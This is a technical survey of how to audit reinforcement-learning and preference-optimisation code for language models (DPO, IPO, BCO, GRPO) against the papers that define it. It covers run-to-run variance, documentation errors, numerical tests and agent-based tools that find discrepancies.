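Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked at a question that short experiments can't answer, which is whether a change makes a model better in the end or only gets it there sooner. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model learning mathematics, and fitted this curve to each run's pass rate R on held-out questions:

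```
R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / ( 1 + (C_mid/C)^B )
```

C is the compute spent, and R_0 is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling the run approaches, C_mid is the compute needed for half the total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose two methods start at 0.20. The first has a ceiling of 0.55, with B = 2 and C_mid = 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 0.60, with B = 1 and C_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours. After 1,000 GPU-hours the first leads 0.375 to 0.333, but after 16,000 the second leads slightly, 0.556 to 0.549. Researchers who stopped at 1,000 GPU-hours would recommend the wrong method for a long run.

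Khatri and colleagues found that how the code combines token losses and scales advantages mainly affects efficiency. Three ways of scaling advantages gave similar results. The type of loss changed the performance ceiling, and GSPO and CISPO had much higher ceilings than DAPO. Computing the model's final layer in 32-bit numbers, in both the trainer and the generator, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, although none of these objectives specifies numerical precision.

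Khatri and colleagues preferred DAPO's published rule for combining token losses, which gives each question equal weight, to an average over all the tokens in a batch. This seems to conflict with *Tricks or Traps?*, which favours a method it calls "token-level". The paper's formula for that method covers the tokens of one question, but its text describes an average over all samples. If the code followed the formula, the two studies favour the same rule under different names.

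### One algorithm in several libraries

The most direct test would be to run one algorithm in several libraries with the same data, model and settings. There is little published evidence of this kind. The closest comes from Qi and colleagues' precision experiments, in which ordinary GRPO peaked 11 points higher in Oat than in verl. However, Qi and colleagues were studying number formats and didn't trace the gap to a line of code.

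*Rollout Cards* (2026), which proposes a reporting standard for research on AI agents, collects similar cases from bug reports. In one, OpenRLHF's reward curves diverged between two minor versions of the vLLM engine, even with the same seed. In another, verl silently produced empty responses and training continued. *Rollout Cards* also argues that two results labelled "GRPO" aren't comparable unless the papers specify the variant. People file bug reports when something has gone wrong, so these cases are a biased sample and can't be used to estimate the size of the typical difference.

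### Variation between seeds and between tests

Two runs of the same code can also differ a great deal. Two of Huang and colleagues' four PPO runs at 1 billion parameters drifted far from the SFT model, with KL divergences of about 50 and 85. These runs earned more reward than the others, even after the KL penalty, but the judge preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Some of the summaries from these two models joined dozens of words without spaces. If Huang and colleagues had trained only one model at this size, their conclusion about PPO would have depended on the seed.

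Human feedback makes repeated runs expensive. Ziegler and colleagues found that collecting labels during training, instead of beforehand, improved news summaries by about three points on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap. They warn that this gain could be largely noise, because they couldn't afford to repeat the human-labelled runs with several random seeds.

Li found that the seed never reached the PyTorch component that orders the training examples, so offline runs with different seeds produced identical models and a reported variation of zero. After Li fixed this, DPO at 3 billion parameters had a standard deviation of 2.0 points over two runs. At 1.5 billion, it was 0.6 points over three runs in one experiment and 2.3 over five in another, so a handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of the spread.

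If the standard deviation between runs is 2 points and each method has five runs, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 1.3 points. A reported gain of 2 points could easily be due to chance. With one run each, the standard error is about 2.8 points.

The test set also adds uncertainty. If a model answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1−p)/n). *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a study of GRPO on GSM8K, gives a standard error of about 1.1 points for the benchmark's 1,319 questions. On a 30-question AIME exam, if a model tries each question once with a 40% chance of answering it correctly, the standard error of its score is about 9 points.

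Testing both models on the same questions gives a more precise estimate of the difference between their scores. If their results differ on only 100 of the 1,319 GSM8K questions, the standard error of the difference is about 0.8 points, roughly half what it would be with separate sets of questions. But this reduces only the noise from the test, and another training run could still give a different result.

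Some apparent effects of implementation will therefore turn out to be noise, and so will some apparent advantages of new algorithms. Differences like the nine points between the two versions of ORPO are harder to dismiss as noise. Some departures from a paper improve the algorithm, as the additions to PPO and the removal of the supervised term from ORPO did. Such changes are a problem when a paper credits the gain to something else.

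### What goes wrong in evaluations

A badly implemented baseline makes a new method look better than it is. Researchers usually debug their own method until it works, but they may run the older one once with a library's default settings. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' summarisation test, a method no better than tuned ASFT would have beaten the untuned version by 43 points. Comparisons of TRPO with PPO had a similar problem, because only the PPO code had the additions.

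Dr. GRPO scored 7.3 points higher than SimpleRL-Zero on AIME 2024, but the two differed in at least three ways. Dr. GRPO changes how token losses are combined and how advantages are scaled, and SimpleRL-Zero used PPO. *Rollout Cards*, although a paper about implementation, presents the lead as the effect of the change to token losses alone.

The same mistake is more serious when the result concerns safety. Suppose a developer finds that a PPO-trained model doesn't exploit flaws in its reward model, and credits the clipping for keeping the policy close to its starting point. Engstrom and colleagues' measurements suggest that the learning rate and the other additions may account for much of this effect. A later team could keep the clipping, change the learning-rate schedule and end up with a model that exploits those flaws, without knowing why.

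Results from a few seeds can mislead in the same way. Huang and colleagues used the same KL coefficient in all four of their smallest PPO runs, but only two avoided over-optimisation. Anyone who saw only those two might have concluded that the penalty was strong enough to prevent it.

A replication can also test a different method from the one it names. Li reports that the smallest model's GSM8K score fell from 19.56% to 0.15% after training with CISPO, a result Li calls pathological. Khatri and colleagues, using different models and tasks, chose CISPO as their best loss. The two papers also describe the method differently. Khatri and colleagues weight each token's gradient by a truncated importance ratio, treated as a constant, whereas Li describes a "sentence-level" variant of GRPO with clipping for each token. A fault in Li's code or a different algorithm under the same name seems at least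 as likely to explain the low score as a failure of CISPO itself.

Even in a shared codebase, where every method uses the same data loader and optimiser, someone has to write each method's loss. A mistake in that loss affects every run of the method, so using more seeds doesn't remove the error. Li's table, for example, describes EXO as "exponentiated gradient", while Hugging Face's version reverses the direction of the KL divergence. Checking whether these are the same loss requires comparing the code with the original paper.

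## Auditing by reading: comparing the description with the code line by line

Researchers found many of the discrepancies described so far by reading a paper and its code side by side. This takes little effort because it requires no model training and the code that computes a preference loss is usually short. Confirming which code and settings were used in the original run is harder, as is noticing operations that are missing from the paper.

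### Fixing the version and the settings

An auditor first has to identify the run, which requires the training script, the exact commit of the training library, the versions of its dependencies, and the revisions of the dataset and starting model. PyTorch's torchtune library links to TRL's loss by commit and line number, so the link will lead to the same line even if TRL's developers later move or delete the function. Links to documentation are less dependable because Hugging Face keeps separate copies for the stable releases and the development version, and a reader can easily open the wrong one.

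The auditor also needs the resolved settings, meaning the values the program held after combining the script, any configuration files and the defaults. The quick-start script in Hugging Face's DPO documentation names only a model and a dataset, but the configuration behind it has more than 130 settings. TRL inherits most of them from the Transformers library and changes some of the defaults. For example, the default learning rate is 5e-5 in Transformers and 1e-6 in TRL's DPO trainer, so an auditor who checked the wrong library would be off by a factor of fifty. If `auto_find_batch_size` is on, the trainer shrinks the batch until it fits in memory, so the run may not have used the batch size in the saved configuration.

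To find the loss function a run used, an auditor should start from the trainer that the script creates and follow the calls from there. Searching the library for a familiar formula may turn up a function that never ran. For example, Hugging Face recommends changing a training objective in TRL by writing a subclass of the trainer with its own `compute_loss` method, and shows how to replace the DPO loss with a hinge loss this way. The configuration for such a run could still list the loss as "sigmoid", TRL's name for ordinary DPO.

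Papers have versions too, so it is worth recording which one the audit used. In TRL's paper index, Hugging Face credits its recommended settings for BCO, which trains a classifier on good and bad responses, to "Section C of the paper". But in the April 2024 version of *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024), Appendix C covers a detail of KTO, and the training settings are in Appendix E. A later version may have relettered the appendices.

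### From the paper to the code

The first pass starts by listing everything the paper states about the method in its equations, algorithm boxes, main text and appendices. *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of language-model agents that does this automatically, and the instructions given to the agents would also suit a human reader. Each entry should contain one claim that can be checked separately. The reader shouldn't add details that the paper doesn't support, and if the paper follows an earlier method or dataset split, has to look up that source.

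Rafailov and colleagues' short description of their training settings, for example, contains at least five claims. Each needs its own entry, because the code can match some and differ on others.

It helps to list equations separately even when they seem to repeat each other. The IPO paper, by Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, writes τ for the coefficient that this account calls β. Its derivation and its final loss differ by a factor:

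```
derivation:    ½·[ (h − 1/τ)² + h² ]  =  ( h − 1/(2τ) )² + 1/(4τ²)
final loss:    τ·( h − 1/(2τ) )²
```

The constant 1/(4τ²) has no effect on training, and the extra τ in the second line changes the size of the gradient but not the location of the minimum. At the start of training, when h = 0, the derivative with respect to h has magnitude 1 for every τ with the factor, and 1/τ without it, which is 10 at τ = 0.1 and 100 at τ = 0.01. AdamW cancels most of this difference, but it matters if the code clips gradients or adds a second loss with a fixed weight. The Cerebras copy of TRL's function omits the factor, so it matches the derivation but not the algorithm box, which repeats the final loss. An auditor should record both the match and the mismatch, and note that the paper is inconsistent.

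For each claim, the auditor then finds the line of code that implements it and the setting that decides whether that line runs. For example, the DPO configuration in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.dpo* includes a switch called `preference_average_log_probs`. The DPO equation uses a sum of log probabilities, so whether a run matched the paper depends on how that switch was set.

### From the code back to the paper

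The first pass can find places where the code differs from the paper or omits something the paper describes. It cannot find operations that the paper never mentions, because they are not on the list of claims. In the second pass, the reader therefore starts from the optimiser step and works backwards through every operation that can change the gradient, checking whether the paper describes each one.

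When the model is a mixture of experts, TRL's DPO trainer adds a load-balancing loss, with a default weight of 0.001, to discourage the model from sending most tokens to a few of its sub-networks. The DPO equation has no such term, so someone who worked through the equation symbol by symbol would have no reason to look for one in the code. The term may well be sensible, but it means that training no longer minimises the DPO loss alone.

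By default, TRL also lowers the learning rate linearly to zero over the run, whereas Rafailov and colleagues mention only a warm-up. The decay halves the average learning rate compared with holding it at its peak.

Some settings change the loss without changing its name. With `loss_type` left at "sigmoid", `ld_alpha` reduces the weight of the longer response's extra tokens, `use_weighting` applies WPO's weights to the pairs, and `f_divergence_type` replaces the KL divergence with another measure. The DPO trainer's `label_smoothing` is also easy to confuse with `label_smoothing_factor`, which comes from Transformers. The auditor has to read each branch of the loss function and check the resolved settings to see which branches ran.

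Most of the operations found this way will be ordinary engineering, and only the important ones count as omissions from the paper. But to explain a model's behaviour, it's safer to start with a long list and remove only the operations that were switched off in the run.

### A correspondence table for DPO

The table below shows the results of both passes on TRL's DPO trainer with its default settings, as Hugging Face documented them in August 2026. The last three rows come from the second pass.

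| Paper term | Name in TRL | Settings that can change it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log σ | `loss_type` "sigmoid" | `loss_type`, `use_weighting`, `f_divergence_type` | match |
| log-probability of a response | `logps/chosen`, `logps/rejected` (logged values) | `ld_alpha`, `max_length` | open until someone reads the line that combines the tokens |
| π_ref | `ref_model` | `ref_model`, `sync_ref_model` | match if training starts from the SFT model that wrote the responses |
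| β = 0.1, or 0.5 for summarisation | `beta` | `beta` | match, except for summarisation |
| batch of 64 | `per_device_train_batch_size` | the same, `gradient_accumulation_steps`, number of GPUs | match on eight GPUs |
| RMSprop | `optim` | `optim` | changed default (AdamW) |
| warm-up over 150 steps | `warmup_steps` | `warmup_steps` | changed default (none) |
| not mentioned | `lr_scheduler_type` | `lr_scheduler_type` | unspecified in the paper |
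| not mentioned | `max_grad_norm` | `max_grad_norm` | unspecified in the paper |
| not mentioned | `router_aux_loss_coef` | `router_aux_loss_coef` | possible paper omission, for mixture-of-experts models only |

These verdicts are provisional because they rely on documentation. In a finished audit, each would include a file and line number at the pinned commit. Reading the library can't settle every row, because the verdict on the reference model depends on where the dataset's responses came from, and the batch size depends on the hardware.

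In the paper index, Hugging Face also gives a configuration "to reproduce the paper's setting" for DPO. It sets the batch size to 64 per device, for a total of 512 on eight GPUs, and leaves the optimiser and warm-up at TRL's defaults. On eight GPUs, TRL's default batch size would be closer to the paper's than the one in this configuration.

### Errors in the documentation

A library's documentation is a third description of the method, alongside the paper and the code, and it can disagree with either. It is most useful where the developers say that their implementation departs from the paper. In the paper index, for example, Hugging Face describes its ScaleRL configuration as a partial reproduction and its REINFORCE++ configuration as an approximation. But in November 2025, Hugging Face still labelled the index "under construction" and invited contributions. It had removed the label by August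 2026, but several errors remained.

#### The formula for BCO

The index gives the DPO formula for "bco_pair", TRL's version of BCO for preference pairs, but Jung and colleagues define a different loss. Let r_w and r_l be the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, each equal to β times the response's log-ratio. Then, for a pair:

```
DPO:   −log σ( r_w − r_l )
BCO:   −log σ( r_w − δ ) − log σ( −(r_l − δ) )
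```

The shift δ is the midpoint between the average reward of good responses and the average reward of bad ones, which the code tracks with a moving average. Jung and colleagues prove that the BCO loss is always greater than the DPO loss. With δ = 0, the proof takes one line of algebra:

```
(1 + e^(−r_w))·(1 + e^(r_l))  =  1 + e^(−(r_w − r_l)) + e^(−r_w) + e^(r_l)
```

The logarithm of the left side is the BCO loss, and the logarithm of the first two terms on the right is the DPO loss. The other two terms are positive, so the BCO loss is larger. Lowering the BCO loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, but training on the two losses can change a model in quite different ways.

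Suppose δ is 0, and training has lowered the chosen response's reward to −2 and the rejected one's to −4. The DPO loss depends only on the difference, which is 2, so it treats the pair as well ranked and comes to just 0.127. It pushes the chosen reward up and the rejected reward down with the same strength, 0.119. The BCO loss is 2.145, and it pushes the chosen reward up with a strength of 0.881 and the rejected reward down with only 0.018. A reader who trusted the formula in the index would expect a "bco_pair" model to let the probabilities of chosen responses fall as freely as DPO does.

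Other parts of the documentation suggest that TRL's code is closer to the BCO paper than to the index. The DPO documentation describes "bco_pair" as a binary classifier. The trainer also doesn't support combining "bco_pair" with other divergences, an option that Hugging Face restricts to losses built on the difference between the two rewards. If the formula in the index were right, "bco_pair" would be one of those losses. Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer*, which documents the separate version for unpaired data, describes a loss function that returns a δ that is a moving average of all implicit rewards.

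To settle the question, an auditor would read the "bco_pair" branch of the loss function at the pinned commit and look for two log-sigmoid terms and a running average. The running average matters because it provides the shift. Jung and colleagues found that the classifier loss did worse than DPO without the shift and about as well with it.

#### The learning rate for IPO

For IPO, Hugging Face recommends a learning rate of 1e-2 and a batch size of 90, and credits both to Section C.1 of the published paper. That section does give both values, but for an experiment without a language model. Azar and colleagues took 1,000 abstract actions, sampled 1,000 random preferences between them, and used the Adam optimiser to fit one number per action. They trained no language models for the paper, and their conclusion lists this as future work.

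The recommended learning rate of 0.01 is 10,000 times TRL's default for DPO. In its early steps, Adam changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate. In the experiment with abstract actions, a change of 0.01 alters an action's relative probability by about 1%. Many of a language model's weights are only a few hundredths, so changing all of them by 0.01 at every step would almost certainly ruin the model within a few steps. Gradient clipping wouldn't prevent this, because Adam rescales the gradient afterwards. Someone who tried this configuration might easily conclude that IPO doesn't work.

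The same page gives a learning rate of 1e-3 for Robust DPO, a variant for noisy labels. That is a thousand times TRL's default, so it is worth checking in the same way.

#### Two GRPO entries

The index entry for Dr. GRPO sets the loss type but not `scale_rewards`, so it reproduces only half of the method.

In its index entry for *Tricks or Traps?*, Hugging Face recommends the "dapo" loss and adds that the code averages over the tokens in a batch but not over the accumulated batch. According to the GRPO trainer's documentation, the code does average over the accumulated batch, and the code that matdou quoted matches this. The note in the index is probably left over from an earlier version.

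### How well language models find discrepancies

Reading a paper and a repository in both directions is slow, which is a reason to give the job to a language model. Baumgärtner and Gurevych built SCICOQA to measure how well models do it. They collected 10,636 issues from 1,890 GitHub repositories linked to papers. A small language model picked out 232 that seemed to report a discrepancy, and the researchers kept 59 after reading them. They also used GPT-5 to extract 132 possible discrepancies from 171 published reports of attempts to reproduce a paper, and kept 65.

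Two language models then checked each of these 124 cases against the paper, the code and the original report, and the researchers resolved disagreements. This left 92 real discrepancies from 72 papers. The check made the benchmark more reliable, but it may also have removed cases that models find hard to confirm, which would make the test somewhat too easy.

To get more examples, the researchers had GPT-5 edit the code in 204 repositories so that it no longer matched the accompanying papers. This produced 543 synthetic discrepancies, about half of them from outside computer science. The synthetic discrepancies are less varied in type, since 78% are differences, compared with 55% of the real ones.

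Each of 22 models received a paper and its code and had to list the discrepancies. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92 real discrepancies (46.7%). The models did worst on paper omissions, on long inputs and on papers that were not in their training data. The last weakness matters when auditing a new method, because a model may do well on a famous paper partly because its training data included what other people wrote about it. Length also matters, because a typical paper and its code together came to about 57,000 tokens, and about a quarter exceeded 100,000.

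Only about 22 of the real discrepancies (24%) concern the loss. If a model finds half of them, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so the benchmark can't precisely measure how well models audit losses.

#### Reading in both directions

Liu and colleagues argue that a single model tends to read in one direction, taking claims from the paper and looking for matching code. Dude divides the work among several agents and checks both directions. One agent extracts claims from the paper, and another searches the code for each claim and judges whether it matches. In the other direction, one agent picks out notable operations in the code and another looks for them in the paper. If the second agent can't find an operation, Dude reports it as a paper omission.

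Each direction of comparison produces different false alarms. Papers describe methods briefly, so an agent may imagine a specific implementation and object when the code does something else that fits the text equally well. A paper agent therefore reviews each objection and, if it goes beyond the text, supplies a more exact description for a code agent to check again. Code contains many details that no paper would mention, so Dude filters these details twice, first by general guidance on which operations matter and then by their relevance to the paper in question.

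Liu and colleagues tested Dude on the 92 real discrepancies in SCICOQA. Recall is the share of these that a method found, and precision is the share of its counted reports that were correct. The figures are for GPT-5.4:

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 58.7% | 91.5% |
| One agent, told to read both ways | 64.1% | 84.3% |
| Several agents debating | 59.8% | 93.2% |
| Several agents reading both ways | 75.0% | 74.2% |
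| Dude without the filters | 81.5% | 74.3% |
| Dude without the review of objections | 75.0% | 87.3% |
| Dude | 80.4% | 93.7% |

Dude found 74 of the 92 discrepancies, compared with 54 for a single agent, and used only 7% more tokens. The debating agents found only one more than the single agent, so adding agents was not enough. The filters removed most of the false alarms but also one real discrepancy. Across four language models, the average gain over a single agent was largest for paper omissions, at 28.5 percentage points, which supports the case for a second pass.

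Liu and colleagues' own single-agent score is a fairer baseline for their 80.4% than the 46.7% is, because they used newer models and a different judge. They also tested different numbers of review rounds on the same 92 cases, which may have tuned the system slightly to the benchmark. Dude can also search the web for work that a paper cites, and unless something blocks it, a search could find the GitHub issue that a test case came from.

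Precision is also hard to measure. When a method reported a valid discrepancy that SCICOQA didn't list, Liu and colleagues left it out of the calculation. They also ran Dude on 20 recent conference papers, where it reported 45 valid discrepancies and 3 invalid ones, while one agent reported 29 valid and 3 invalid. Nobody has a complete list of the discrepancies in those papers, so the share that Dude missed is unknown. The underlying models have improved since these tests, so current ones would probably score higher.

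A larger problem for an audit of a trained model is that these systems can leave out differences that matter. SCICOQA excludes bugs and changed defaults, and a tool that reads only a paper and a repository can't determine which settings a particular run used. Dude's relevance filter could also discard gradient clipping or the load-balancing loss as peripheral to a paper about preferences. It is sensible to have a model search the whole repository for candidate discrepancies and a person read every line between the log-probabilities and the optimiser step, with the resolved settings at hand. Both can misread a line, so any suspected discrepancy still needs a numerical test.

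## Auditing by running: numerical tests of the loss, the reference model and the sampler

A numerical test runs the training code on an input whose correct output the auditor already knows. The quickest tests need one batch and no training, while the slowest needs a second training run in another library. It helps to start with the quick ones, because a fault early in the calculation affects every later result and is harder to trace from those results.

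### Checks before the first update

When DPO starts from its own reference model, h is 0 and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.693, whatever the value of β. The hinge loss in PyTorch's torchtune library starts at 1, and IPO starts at 1/(4β²), which is 25 at β = 0.1. If the code includes the extra factor from the IPO paper's final formula, the loss starts at 2.5 instead, so an auditor can tell from the first value which of the paper's two formulas the programmer used.

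Suppose the code loads the wrong reference model, and one pair has log-ratios of 12 and 8. Their difference h is 4, so at β = 0.1 the DPO loss is about 0.513 and the summed IPO loss is 1. If another pair has log-ratios of 8 and 12, its DPO loss is about 0.913. The average DPO loss over both pairs is about 0.713, which is easy to mistake for log 2 (about 0.693) on a graph. If both log-ratios are 12, the DPO loss is exactly log 2 despite the wrong reference.

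Printing the log-ratios of each pair is therefore safer, since they should all be zero. TRL logs β times their averages as `rewards/chosen` and `rewards/rejected`. According to Hugging Face, TRL also logs the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher reward. Before the first update, this share should be 0 rather than one half, because every pair is tied.

The first loss in a TRL log may already reflect some training, since TRL averages the loss over each logging interval. The auditor can avoid this by running a few hundred steps with the learning rate set to 0, where the loss should be 0.693 at every step. Such a run also exposes active dropout and stored reference log-probabilities that were computed from different text.

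#### What the starting loss misses

Any mistake that affects the policy and the reference model in the same way cancels out at the start of training, so the loss is still 0.693 if the code averages log-probabilities, masks the wrong tokens, cuts off endings or uses the wrong chat template. Swapped labels and label smoothing don't change the initial loss either, because log σ(βh) and log σ(−βh) are equal when h is 0.

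Badly damaged weights can pass a check of the starting DPO loss. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check language-model training. In one test, the loading code transposed some of the weight matrices of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which raised no error because the matrices were square. Supervised training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, and the loss then fell as usual. In DPO, the same loading code would probably damage both the policy and the reference model, and the loss would still start at the expected 0.693.

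An ordinary supervised loss on the chosen responses would expose this fault if the auditor could compare it with a figure from other software. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (Tran and Dang, 2026) began its comparison of two training systems this way. Before any training, both systems computed a loss of 3.672389 for the same model on held-out text.

The starting gradient can reveal a wrong β. At h = 0, the derivative of the loss with respect to h is −β/2 for DPO and −1/β for IPO without the extra factor. Doubling β should therefore double the starting gradient norm for DPO and halve it for IPO. TRL's `grad_norm` is suitable for this test because it is the norm before clipping.

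### Comparing the code with a short independent version

The next test needs a policy that differs from the reference model, so that mistakes no longer cancel. The auditor can use the SFT model as the policy and its base model as the reference, or add small random numbers to the policy's weights. A few preference pairs are enough if the two responses in each pair differ in length. The auditor then implements the loss from the paper and compares its values and gradients with the library's.

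*DPO From Scratch*, an online tutorial, shows how short such a version can be. Its code masks the prompt and shifts the model's outputs by one place, so that each position predicts the next token. It then sums the token log-probabilities and applies the DPO formula.

But an auditor should check some details of the tutorial's code before relying on it. It adds no end-of-sequence token, so its results would differ from those of a library that adds one. It also leaves out a conversion to 32-bit numbers, so if the model returns its outputs in BF16, the summed log-probabilities are in BF16 too. Between 128 and 256, BF16 can represent only whole numbers, so a sum of −200.4 becomes −200. With four such sums per pair, h could be wrong by as much as 2. The rounding doesn't change the loss before training, which is still 0.693 because both models' sums are rounded identically.

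torchtune's DPO loss is a poor choice for checking TRL's, because it derives from TRL's code and may contain the same mistakes. It can also test only the last step of the calculation.

The independent version should start from the original text, since the tokens may be wrong. Wen and colleagues check that every row of training data exactly matches tokens and labels built from the model's official chat template and tokenizer. The check requires no training. Of the 61 problems they found in three training frameworks, 12 concerned the tokens or the loss mask, and 11 of those produced no error message. In one case, the mask left out the token that ends a reply, so the model wasn't trained to stop.

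#### Why gradients need their own comparison

Two versions of a loss can have the same value and different gradients, as happens when a programmer detaches the importance ratio in DeepSeek-V3.2's KL penalty. A useful measure of disagreement is the relative error for each group of weights:

```
s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖
```

Here g is the library's gradient and g_ref is the independent version's. If one gradient is twice the other, s is 1 even though they point in the same direction, so it helps to compare their directions too.

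A test of whether DPO code averages the log-probabilities instead of summing them should use two responses of different lengths, such as 200 and 100 tokens. Averaging then changes the direction of the gradient, which no choice of β can do. If the lengths are equal, averaging has the same effect as a smaller β.

Another way to check a gradient is to change one weight slightly and measure how much the loss changes. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026), a testing library for PyTorch models, includes this as an optional check. The check is good at finding mistakes in hand-written gradients, but it would not find a misused KL estimator because it holds the sampled tokens fixed, as automatic differentiation does.

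### Changes that should make no difference

Some tests, called invariance tests, need no second version, because the auditor knows how the result should respond to a change in the input.

Adding 50 padding tokens to every response should leave each pair's loss unchanged. If the loss changes, the code may be counting padding when it averages, or the model may be processing the padding as text. The second fault can come from the model's own code. Gwardys found three models in Hugging Face's Transformers library (YOSO, MRA and CPM-Ant) that wrongly ignored the attention mask, the input that marks padding, so padding changed their predictions. These models are unusual choices for preference training, but the test is quick enough to run on any model.

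In DPO, replacing one pair in a batch shouldn't change the losses of the other pairs. Gwardys uses the same idea to find models that mix information between the examples in a batch, and it exposed a fault in an image model called GCViT. However, KTO estimates its baseline from the whole batch, and TRL's AOT losses sort values across it, so with these methods the other losses should change.

Splitting a batch into micro-batches should leave the total gradient unchanged. Suppose eight DPO pairs are split into groups of five and three. If the code averages within each group and then averages the two results, each pair in the smaller group gets a weight of 1/6 and each pair in the larger group gets 1/10, when all should get 1/8. An even split would hide this mistake in DPO. In GRPO, the test also needs responses of different lengths, because the code may average over tokens.

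The same test works for different numbers of GPUs. Wen and colleagues found that some weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash received eight times their proper gradient when the software split each layer across eight GPUs, because it summed gradients that it had already summed. AdamW would largely hide such a constant factor, so the auditor should compare gradients before the optimiser uses them.

#### Swapping the labels

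Exchanging the chosen and rejected responses should change h to −h. For DPO, this gives an exact relation between the two losses:

```
loss after swap − loss before swap = β·h
```

In the earlier example with h = 5 and β = 0.1, the loss rises by 0.5, from 0.474 to 0.974. The test finds code that treats the two responses differently, perhaps by truncating only one of them. Suppose code meant to implement length-normalised DPO divides both log-ratios by the length of the chosen response. With log-ratios of 4 and −1 and lengths of 200 and 100, h is 0.025 before the swap and −0.05 after it.

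A loss with its labels consistently reversed would still pass this test, since swapping them again also flips the sign. To find that fault, the auditor can take one small training step on a single pair and check that h increases.

### Comparing the sampler with the trainer

PPO and GRPO also need a test for mismatch between the sampler and the trainer. The auditor generates some responses, saves the sampler's log-probability for every token, and has the trainer recompute them with the same weights. With exact arithmetic, the two log-probabilities for each token would be equal.

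The average difference is a poor measure, because differences of 0.5 and −0.5 cancel. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* instead recorded the average and largest absolute differences.

There is no standard limit for an acceptable difference, but its pattern gives a clue to the cause. Rounding errors usually look irregular, while a missing temperature setting changes the probabilities in a regular way. If the sampler uses a temperature of 0.7 and the trainer uses 1, the gap between the log-probabilities of any two candidate tokens at the same position is always 0.7 times as large in the trainer as in the sampler. This can be checked if the sampler also returns log-probabilities for tokens that it didn't choose. Errors that start at the first token of every response suggest a difference in the prompt or an off-by-one mistake.

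The sampler's weights can also be out of date. To test this, the auditor can make a large change to the trainer's weights, transfer them to the sampler and repeat the comparison. The differences should stay about as small as before if the transfer worked, and be obvious if it failed.

Like VeXact, modified GPU routines can make the two engines agree exactly. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes routines that perform the arithmetic in the same order in both engines. With these routines, the vLLM sampler on four GPUs and the FSDP trainer gave identical probabilities for every token from Qwen3-8B. In a training run on school-level mathematics, the share of problems solved at the first attempt reached 0.73, compared with 0.60 for ordinary BF16. An auditor with such routines can treat any difference between the engines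 as a fault, but with ordinary engines the auditor needs a baseline from a set-up known to work.

### Training on a problem with a known answer

A loss can pass all these tests and still lead to the wrong policy. The auditor can check for this by training on a problem small enough to solve by hand.

IPO can be tested with a single preference pair. At β = 0.1, the summed gap h should rise to 5 and stay there. If the code averages log-probabilities, h keeps rising well past 5.

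For DPO, one pair isn't enough, because the loss keeps falling as h grows. Consider a prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.2. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the three probabilities by 1, e and e²:

```
0.5 × 1 = 0.500     0.3 × e = 0.815     0.2 × e² = 1.478
```

Dividing by the total, 2.793, gives 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529.

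The training labels have to follow the Bradley–Terry model. B should beat A, and C should beat B, with probability σ(0.1), or 52.5%. C should beat A with probability 55.0%. These probabilities are close to 50%, so randomly drawn labels would make the result very noisy. Estimating h for a single comparison with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 40,000 labels. It is easier to include each pair in both orders and weight the two losses by the exact probabilities.

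The three responses should have different lengths, for example 1, 2 and 4 tokens. The first token chooses the response, and any later tokens have a fixed probability of 1 under both models. They add nothing to a sum of log-probabilities, but they do count when the code divides by length. Different faults then lead to different final policies:

| Code | A (1 token) | B (2 tokens) | C (4 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
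| DPO as published | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| log-probabilities averaged | 0.096 | 0.082 | 0.821 |
| reference model left out | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| β set to 0.2 | 0.325 | 0.322 | 0.353 |
| labels swapped | 0.784 | 0.173 | 0.042 |

If all three responses had the same number of tokens, averaging would again be indistinguishable from a smaller β.

The auditor has to look at the probabilities in this test, because the loss barely changes. As the published version goes from the reference model to the optimum, C's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.529, but the average loss falls only from 0.6931 to 0.6907.

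On the same labels, summed IPO should finish at about 0.412, 0.317 and 0.271. These values differ from DPO's because IPO relates preferences to log-ratios differently, so an auditor who expected DPO's values would reject correct IPO code.

The same problem can test policy-gradient methods, which use the rewards directly. With the KL penalty in the reward, the policy should reach the same optimum as DPO, but with the k3 estimator in the loss, it should finish near 0.212, 0.222 and 0.566. The auditor should turn off GRPO's division by the standard deviation for this test, because near the optimum it would make the advantages about 13 times larger, and the penalty would be far too weak to hold the policy there.

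A real language model may also move probability to texts other than A, B and C, in which case the gaps between their log-ratios to the reference model are more reliable than the probabilities themselves. B's log-ratio should be 1 higher than A's, and C's should be 2 higher than A's.

### Comparing two libraries

A differential test gives two implementations the same inputs and compares their results. To find where they diverge, the auditor can compare the token IDs first, then the masks, the log-probability of each token, the loss, the gradient and the updated weights. If the masks are the first to differ, the auditor doesn't need to search the optimiser for the cause.

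Tran and Dang compared entire training runs by fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B on 168,574 medical questions and answers, once with PyTorch and once with numbat, a separate framework written in a different programming language. This was supervised training, so the experiment didn't test a preference loss. After they corrected the faults they found, the losses on held-out text differed by an average of 0.134% over 42 checks.

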